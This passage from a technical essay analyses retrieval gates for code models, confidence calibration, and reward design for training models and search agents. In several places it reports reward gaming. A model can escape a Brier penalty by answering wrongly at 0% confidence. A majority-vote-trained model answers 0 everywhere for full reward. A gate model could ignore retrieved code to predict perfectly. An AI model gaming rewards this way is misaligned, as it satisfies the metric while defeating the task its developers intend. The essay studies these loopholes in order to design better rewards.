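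Crupi and colleagues also had eight models judge whether functions were correct. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the wrong ones. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that o3-mini detected only 11% of the faulty programs that GPT-4 wrote for BigCodeBench. Both results involve older models, but a newer judge can still make the same errors as the model that wrote the code. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, all three models made the same forecast for 87% of the tasks before any work had started, and only 13% of these shared forecasts were right. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model solely for evaluation, but warns that bias may persist because different models share training data.

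An outside check, such as a type checker, could also determine when the system retrieves context. If a draft calls a function that the repository does not define, the system searches and writes the line again. This requires writing a draft and running the type checker on it, but it would catch `format_price` however confident the model was.

### A fair test of a gate

In a fair test, the model may provide the gate's score but neither the labels nor the grades. A team could proceed as follows:

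1. Collect ordinary requests from repositories that were not in the training data of the generator or the gate. Set some repositories aside for choosing the threshold.
2. Complete every request with and without retrieval, using the same generator and settings. If the generator picks tokens at random, repeat both runs several times.
3. Score the completions with unit tests, after checking that the reference passes them and an empty function fails.
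4. Choose the threshold on the repositories set aside, then apply it once to the others.
5. Compare the gate with never retrieving, always retrieving and a random gate that retrieves equally often.

The random gate needs no extra runs. If *Q*₀ is the pass rate without retrieval, *Q*₁ the pass rate with it and *r* the share of requests for which the gate retrieves, the gate's skill is

skill = *Q*(gate) − [(1 − *r*)*Q*₀ + *rQ*₁].

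Let *g* be 1 when the gate retrieves and 0 when it does not, and let *B* be the retrieval benefit. The gate's pass rate is *Q*₀ + E[*gB*], and the random gate's is *Q*₀ + E[*g*]E[*B*]. Their difference is

skill = E[*gB*] − E[*g*]E[*B*] = Cov(*g*, *B*),

the covariance between the decision to search and the benefit of searching. It is zero for any gate whose decisions are unrelated to the benefit, including one that always searches.

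A skilful gate can still do worse than always retrieving. With StarCoder 16B on RepoEval's functions, a random gate that searched half the time would be expected to pass 38.8%. A gate that passed 41.5% at the same search rate would have a skill of 2.7 points, but always retrieving passes 42.9%. The gate would be worth using only if halving the searches justified losing 1.4 points.

Measuring such differences takes many requests. If retrieval changes the result for 15% of requests and the gate skips half of the searches, the gate and constant retrieval can differ on only about 7.6% of requests. The standard error of the difference is then about √(0.076/*n*) for *n* requests. For a one-point difference to equal two standard errors, the team needs about 3,000 functions with tests, nearly seven times as many as RepoEval has, and even more if many come from the same repository.

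The team can also test whether self-assessment adds anything by having a different model of similar size make the same decisions from the same input. If that model's decisions are just as good for this generator, the gate is using features of the request rather than information only the generator has about its own abilities.

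## When a model is trained on its own answers and searches

A gate can pass a fair test and still fail after the next round of training, because training can change when the model needs retrieved context, which is what the gate predicts. Training also affects how confident the model is in its answers. And because the gate controls which searches run, it determines which examples it can be trained on later.

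### Labels from an earlier model

The labels that Wu and colleagues used to train Repoformer record when retrieval helped StarCoderBase 1B before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then changed both how well the model completes code alone and how well it uses retrieved code. The results for the 1B variants on CrossCodeLongEval show the effect on the average benefit of retrieval, measured in edit similarity:

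| Version of the 1B model | Chunks: without → with retrieval | Benefit | Function bodies: without → with retrieval | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original StarCoderBase | 60.09 → 63.73 | 3.64 | 47.49 → 50.50 | 3.01 |
| Trained to fill gaps, without retrieved code | 66.25 → 68.85 | 2.60 | 49.01 → 52.12 | 3.11 |
| Trained to fill gaps, with retrieved code | 66.49 → 70.45 | 3.96 | 49.02 → 53.90 | 4.88 |
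| Repoformer | 66.22 → 69.95 | 3.73 | 49.77 → 53.56 | 3.79 |

Training the model to fill gaps in code cut the benefit of retrieval on chunks by more than a quarter, presumably because the model could now complete more of them from the current file. Training it with retrieved code raised the benefit again. In Repoformer, these two changes nearly cancel on chunks, but on function bodies the benefit is about a quarter larger than it was for the model that produced the labels.

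Even where the average stays the same, the requests that benefit may change. Wu and colleagues found that, on requests where Repoformer triggered retrieval, the retrieved code improved Repoformer's completions more often than StarCoderBase's and harmed them less often. Some of the negative labels are therefore probably wrong for the finished model.

Models of up to 16 billion parameters were also trained on the same labels. On RepoEval's function bodies, always retrieving raised the pass rate by 3.5 points for StarCoderBase 1B, 4.8 for the 3B model, 5.9 for the 7B model and 8.1 for StarCoder 16B. Labels from the smallest model therefore understate how often retrieval helps the largest one pass unit tests. Gains in edit similarity, on which the labels are based, show no such trend (8.0, 6.5, 6.2 and 7.4 points), which may be one reason the reused labels worked as well as they did.

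In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such labels can go out of date. They trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Between training steps 100 and 300, the share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3%. If the questions were the same at both points, at least 11.6 of every 100 had stopped needing a search. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy was 42.8% when labels were fixed before training and 45.8% when they were renewed during training. The number of searches was nearly the same (1.07 and 1.13 per question), so the newer labels evidently led to better-placed searches, or at least better use of them.

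A team can find out whether it needs new labels by relabelling a sample. Suppose 30 of 100 old examples have a positive label, and with the current model, retrieval improves 20 of those 30 and 15 of the other 70. A gate that had learned the old labels perfectly would miss 15 of the 35 requests that now benefit from retrieval, and a third of its searches would bring no improvement, even though 75 of the 100 labels are still right. Relabelling 500 examples takes 1,000 completions, while relabelling all of Repoformer's 360,000 would take 720,000.

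An old label stays valid if the new model writes the same code as the old one both with and without retrieval. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar distinction to correct the confidence of chat models, which are often overconfident even though the pre-trained models they are built from are well calibrated. Copying the pre-trained model's confidence made the chat model underconfident, because when the two gave different answers, the pre-trained model's confidence applied only to its own answer. Using only the questions on which both models agreed reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 23.7 to 8.6 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B on MMLU. A correction fitted to labelled answers reduced it to 9.8.

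Retraining on new labels changes the model again, so a team may have to relabel and retrain until the labels stop changing. It can avoid this by leaving the generator unchanged and training only a separate gate, such as a probe. The labels then stay current until someone replaces the generator, the retriever or the code they work on.

### What a reward teaches the model to report

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model answers a question several times, a program gives each answer a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the model must also state its confidence *c*, and its answer is right with probability *p*. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is *p* whatever the value of *c*, so training does not encourage the model to report doubt.

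A penalty equal to the Brier score, the squared difference between *c* and the outcome, supplies one. Its expected value is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is smallest when *c* = *p*. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, the two rewards compare as follows:

| Stated confidence | Expected reward for correctness | Expected Brier penalty |
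|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The Brier penalty is not safe by itself. With honest confidence it comes to *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is zero. A model can therefore avoid the whole penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. Adding the reward for correctness removes this loophole, because the expected total becomes

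*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²,

and a better answer always earns more. If the penalty counts double, the total is 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative for any question that the model gets right less than half the time. Giving up on such questions earns 0, which is more.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested these predictions on three models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. One test used HotpotQA questions with two of the supplied source texts removed at random, so that the model sometimes lacked what it needed. Another used the mathematics problems of DeepMath. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 3B after training was:

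| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 39.4% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 38.0% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, accuracy on HotpotQA fell proportionally most on the hard questions, as the calculation predicts, and the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But on another collection, BigMath, the double penalty hardly changed accuracy, even on hard problems, of which the model solved fewer than a third. Models rewarded only for correctness were generally the most overconfident.

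Tan and colleagues scored confidence in the answer. For a retrieval gate, the Brier score should use whether retrieval improved the completion as its outcome, so that the model scores best by reporting the chance that retrieval will help. This creates its own loophole when the same model predicts the benefit and writes the code. If the model ignored all retrieved code, retrieval would never help, and it could predict that perfectly. The reward therefore also has to include the quality of the completion written with retrieved code.

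### Supervised training against reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce given answers. The training loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs, which in principle favours calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with two methods based on rewards or preferences. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards each answer according to how much better it scores than the model's other answers to the same question. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

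They trained Qwen3-4B for 1,600 steps with each method, on the same data from seven benchmarks. For classification tasks, they took confidence from the probabilities of the possible labels. For open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "Yes". The averages were:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | AUROC | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
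|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. The averages support this only for DPO's effect on ranking. GRPO left the ranking almost unchanged and slightly reduced the calibration gap, a reduction that Xie and colleagues attribute to higher accuracy. The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment is better evidence that supervised training can make confidence more reliable than that reinforcement learning makes it less so.

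For mathematics and trivia, supervised training used only the model's own correct solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the solutions supplied with the dataset lowered it to 83.1%. Training on its own output did not harm the model here because only solutions that matched the reference answers were kept.

Supervised fine-tuning also made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to retrieve. Xie and colleagues had the system retrieve text for TriviaQA questions when confidence fell below a threshold, then return whichever of its two answers had the higher confidence. With the original model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% only increased retrieval from 25% to 31% of questions, because most confidence values were close to 0 or 1. After fine-tuning, the same change increased retrieval from 1.6%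 to 83.5%, so a team could use the threshold to control how often the system retrieved. At a threshold of 70%, the system retrieved for 58% of questions and gained 18.8 points of accuracy, compared with 19.8 for always retrieving. Retrieving for a random 58% of questions would be expected to gain about 11.4 points, although some of the advantage over random retrieval may come from choosing between the two answers.

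Supervised training can also go on too long. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on science questions and trained two image classifiers. In all three, calibration was best early in training and then worsened, while accuracy rose only slightly. The usual loss keeps pushing the probability of each training answer towards 100%, even for questions where the model should stay unsure. A team that monitors only accuracy would train past the point where the model's confidence is most useful to a gate.

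### When the model's own confidence is the reward

Reference answers are expensive, so some researchers use the model's own confidence as the reward, or reward an answer for agreeing with the majority of the model's attempts. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) reported that using confidence as the reward can improve calibration. For each question, a frozen copy of the model wrote ten solutions. The researchers ranked these by the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at each position, averaged over the final answer. They then trained a second model to predict this ranking and used its scores as the reward.

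Gemma 2 2B's calibration gap on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 16.1 to 5.1 percentage points, while its accuracy stayed at 97%. When the same rankings were used as preference pairs for DPO, the gap rose to 18.8 points. With Phi-2 on commonsense questions, the reward-based version reduced the gap from 25.1 to 19.6 points and raised accuracy from 54.5% to 61.1%. On two sets of arithmetic problems, the gap shrank slightly for a poorly calibrated Qwen model and grew slightly for Gemma.

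Other experiments ended in collapse. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems, using either majority voting or one of four confidence measures as the reward. With majority voting, accuracy at first rose as much as with real answers, then fell while the reward kept rising. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the product of all token probabilities produced very short answers, because each further token lowers the product. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

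*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B worked out the right result in its reasoning but then gave 0 as its final answer. It did this across unrelated problems, and it received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

The mathematics of majority voting explains the pattern. In an idealised update, rewarding the most common answer multiplies its odds by a constant factor greater than 1. Suppose a code model writes `item.price)` in 40% of its drafts, the correct `item.price, order.currency)` in 35% and other things in the rest. If each round of training doubles the odds of the most common draft, they rise from 0.67 to 21 in five rounds. The wrong draft then has a probability of 96%, and the correct one less than 3%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves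 that this reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 single problems, one at a time, rewarding low entropy. In 22 cases, the training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. It corrected two wrong answers and made one correct answer wrong.

Such rewards can therefore work only when the model's preferences are already mostly right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that rewarding low entropy requires the model to already give good solutions a useful probability and its confidence to correlate with correctness on the task. A model writing code that uses a private framework may not meet either condition.

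The successful experiment differed from the collapses in several ways. Van Niekerk and colleagues ranked the solutions once, with a frozen model, so the model in training could not raise its reward just by making its attempts more alike. Gemma on ARC Easy was also a favourable case, because it was right 97% of the time. Overconfidence can therefore account for at most 3 of the 16 points in its original calibration gap. The rest must have been underconfidence, which training for higher confidence would reduce. Phi-2's accuracy rose by more than its gap shrank, so better answers alone could explain the smaller gap.

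The successes may also have come from the early phase of training, before any decline. He and colleagues group this kind of self-feedback with the rewards that collapsed, though they did not test it. They found that small training sets can avoid collapse.

Errors in the reward do not always spoil training. A model trained on six problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong still learned to solve two others that it had previously got wrong. To explain when majority votes can replace real answers, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the reward errors across a whole batch of problems share a common component. Scattered errors can largely cancel, but shared errors add up, as when a model leaves out the same argument in every call to a company's framework.

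This kind of training can also disable a gate that searches when confidence is low. As the model's confidence rises on every request, fewer requests fall below the threshold, until the gate stops searching. The reward would still improve, so a team that watched only the reward could miss the problem. Running the code provides a reward that does not depend on the model's confidence.

### Searches that never happen

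A gate in use can also fail to learn because it gets no data on what the skipped searches would have achieved. Suppose it estimates that retrieval would improve 10% of completions for a certain kind of request, when the true share is 60%. If it searches only when the estimate exceeds 20%, it never searches for these requests, so the estimate stays at 10% however many arrive. Over 1,000 such requests, retrieval could have improved about 600 completions.

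The opposite mistake is easier to discover. If the estimate is 60% and the true figure is 10%, the gate searches every time. The system can then compare each completion with one written from the current file alone, and these comparisons will soon show that most searches add nothing.

The simplest remedy is to search at random in a small share of the cases that the gate would skip. At 5%, 1,000 requests give 50 observations. If retrieval improves 60% of them, the standard error of the observed share is

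√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069,

or about 7 points. The observed share will usually lie between 46% and 74%, which is far above the threshold of 20%. Correcting an error this large takes even less evidence. With only ten random searches, which 200 requests would supply, retrieval would improve more than two of the ten completions in about 99% of cases.

Collecting enough data on rare kinds of request takes much longer. If calls to a private framework make up 4% of skipped requests, 1,000 skipped requests include 40 such calls, and random searches cover only two of them. Collecting 50 observations would take 25,000 skipped requests. A team that suspects a weakness in a particular kind of request should therefore run random searches on it more often.

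The team also has to weight the observations when it retrains the gate. If the system compares both completions for every request above the threshold but for only 5% of those below it, each comparison below the threshold represents 20 requests, so it should count 20 times. Without the weights, the training data would consist mostly of requests for which the gate already searches.

Each observation requires a completion with retrieval, one without, and a way to tell which is better. A tool could compare both completions with the code in the file an hour later, but this favours the one the programmer saw. If the programmer accepts `item.price)` without noticing the missing currency, the wrong call becomes the reference, and the correct call, which the programmer never saw, is scored as worse. Unit tests avoid this bias. If there are none, the system can at least choose at random which completion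 to show.

The parallel system that Wu and colleagues assumed in their speed tests could collect such data with little extra work, because it already starts both completions for every request. If it let the unused completion finish in 5% of cases, the two could be compared without delaying the programmer.

During training, a system can try every question both with and without search. Tang and colleagues use this to label which questions need search, having their agent make several attempts each way. A question counts as needing no search if at least two attempts without search succeed. It counts as needing search if every attempt without search fails and at least one with search succeeds. All other questions remain undetermined.

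The first of these rules measures how well the agent does without searching, not how much searching helps. If two of five attempts succeeded without search and all five with it, the question would still count as needing no search, even though searching raised the success rate from 40% to 100%. However, requiring three successes instead of two lowered the final accuracy from 45.8% to 43.7%, and requiring four lowered it to 43.0%.

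### Agents that search too much or too little

A search agent decides repeatedly whether to search again or answer. When Tang and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, attempts without any search had almost disappeared by step 50 of training. The share of searches made after the agent already had enough evidence rose to about 50%. This reward does not penalize searches, so searching increases the expected reward whenever it is slightly more likely to help than to harm.

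Subtracting a fixed amount for each search had the opposite effect. The number of searches dropped sharply, accuracy fell below that of the agent trained without a penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250. Tang and colleagues explain that a uniform penalty also discourages searches the agent needs. The problem may have made itself worse, because an agent that has almost stopped searching has few chances to learn when a search is worth the penalty.

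*SAAS* makes the penalty depend on the question. If *N* is the number of searches and *N*ₘᵢₙ the smallest number in any successful attempt with search, a fully correct answer earns

1 − α*N* if the question needs no search,

1 − α · max(0, *N* − *N*ₘᵢₙ) if it needs search,

and 1 if the question is undetermined. The constant α sets the size of the penalty. Other answers earn partial credit for word overlap with the reference and receive no search penalty, so the agent cannot gain by giving a quick wrong answer.

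The penalty starts only when accuracy on held-out questions has stopped improving, so that the agent first learns to use search. When the penalty applied from the beginning, accuracy was 40.9% instead of 45.8%. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the results for two sizes of Qwen2.5 were:

| System | 3B: accuracy | 3B: searches per question | 7B: accuracy | 7B: searches per question | 7B: unnecessary searching |
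|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% |
| StepSearch | 38.7% | 1.69 | 47.6% | 1.69 | 99.9% |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 | 100% |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% |

The last column shows how often the agent searched for questions it could answer without searching. HiPRAG also penalises unnecessary searches, yet it searched for all of these questions. *SAAS* more than halved the number of searches at the 7B size, but its accuracy was 1.1 points lower than HiPRAG's. It still searched for nearly half of the questions that did not require a search.

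Other designers worry more about agents that stop too early. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists ReZero, which rewards repeated searches, and Pangu DeepDiver, which rewards extra search calls. *Harness-1* (2026) describes an agent that collects a set of documents. The agent's penalty for long searches starts only at 20 turns and never exceeds 0.02, but it receives a reward of −0.2 if it ends with an empty set. The right balance depends on the resources a search uses and how often it helps, which can differ greatly between a web search and a lookup in a small repository.

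The *SAAS* experiments use only general-knowledge questions, so it is unclear how well such penalties would work for coding agents. Excess context could matter more for these agents, because whatever they read usually stays in the prompt. If an agent opens an unneeded 2,000-token file at step 5 of a 30-step task, the file stays in the input for the next 25 steps, which adds 50,000 input tokens to process unless the system reuses earlier computation. The file can also mislead the model at each of those steps, and Pan and colleagues found that polluted context did more harm than missing context.

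A team could adapt the comparison by having an agent attempt each task with and without access to the other files, then using unit tests to determine which attempts succeed. Counting searches is harder to adapt, because a lucky guess after opening one file would set *N*ₘᵢₙ to 1. The reward would then penalise an agent for opening a second file to check how a function is used, and with enough such penalties, the agent would learn to stop checking.

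Training data can also determine how well a model completes code when the prompt includes retrieved code it doesn't need. Repoformer's training examples include retrieved code only where that code improved the completion. The model was therefore never trained on prompts in which every retrieved chunk was useless, although a helpful set of three chunks may include irrelevant ones. Adding retrieved code to some of the examples where it didn't improve the completion would provide that training.

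### Predicting failure from the first step

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents to forecast whether they would complete a task. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters played text-based games, mainly ALFWorld, where the agent carries out household tasks. After each action, the agent stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The main training method ran six attempts at each task. It rewarded task success and also gave every forecast a Brier reward based on the attempt's final outcome.

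In ALFWorld, the average gap between confidence and outcome fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this drop came from the agent learning that success is rare. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, and only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts last longer.

After training, the agent's forecasts also separated successful attempts from failed ones more reliably. Over the first three steps of an attempt, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training and between 56% and 66% did afterwards. The agent's success rate on the tasks stayed at about 20%.

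The forecasts mainly distinguished between tasks. Before training, the agent stated exactly 50% confidence at the first step of all 64 tasks in one test where it always took its most likely output. After training, the AUROC at the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action, was between 0.64 and 0.70. But when Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, training brought no detectable improvement in ALFWorld. In another game, TextWorld, training improved this comparison by 0.07 over the first three steps.

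Forecasts of this kind suit a retrieval gate, which decides early, better than a system that tries to detect a failing attempt midway. But they estimate only the chance of failure. To estimate the benefit of searching, an agent could learn two forecasts, one for attempts with search and one for attempts without, each with its own Brier reward, and take the difference between them. If each forecast is typically off by 10 points and the errors are independent, the difference is typically off by 14, which is more than the average gain from retrieval in most of the experiments on code.
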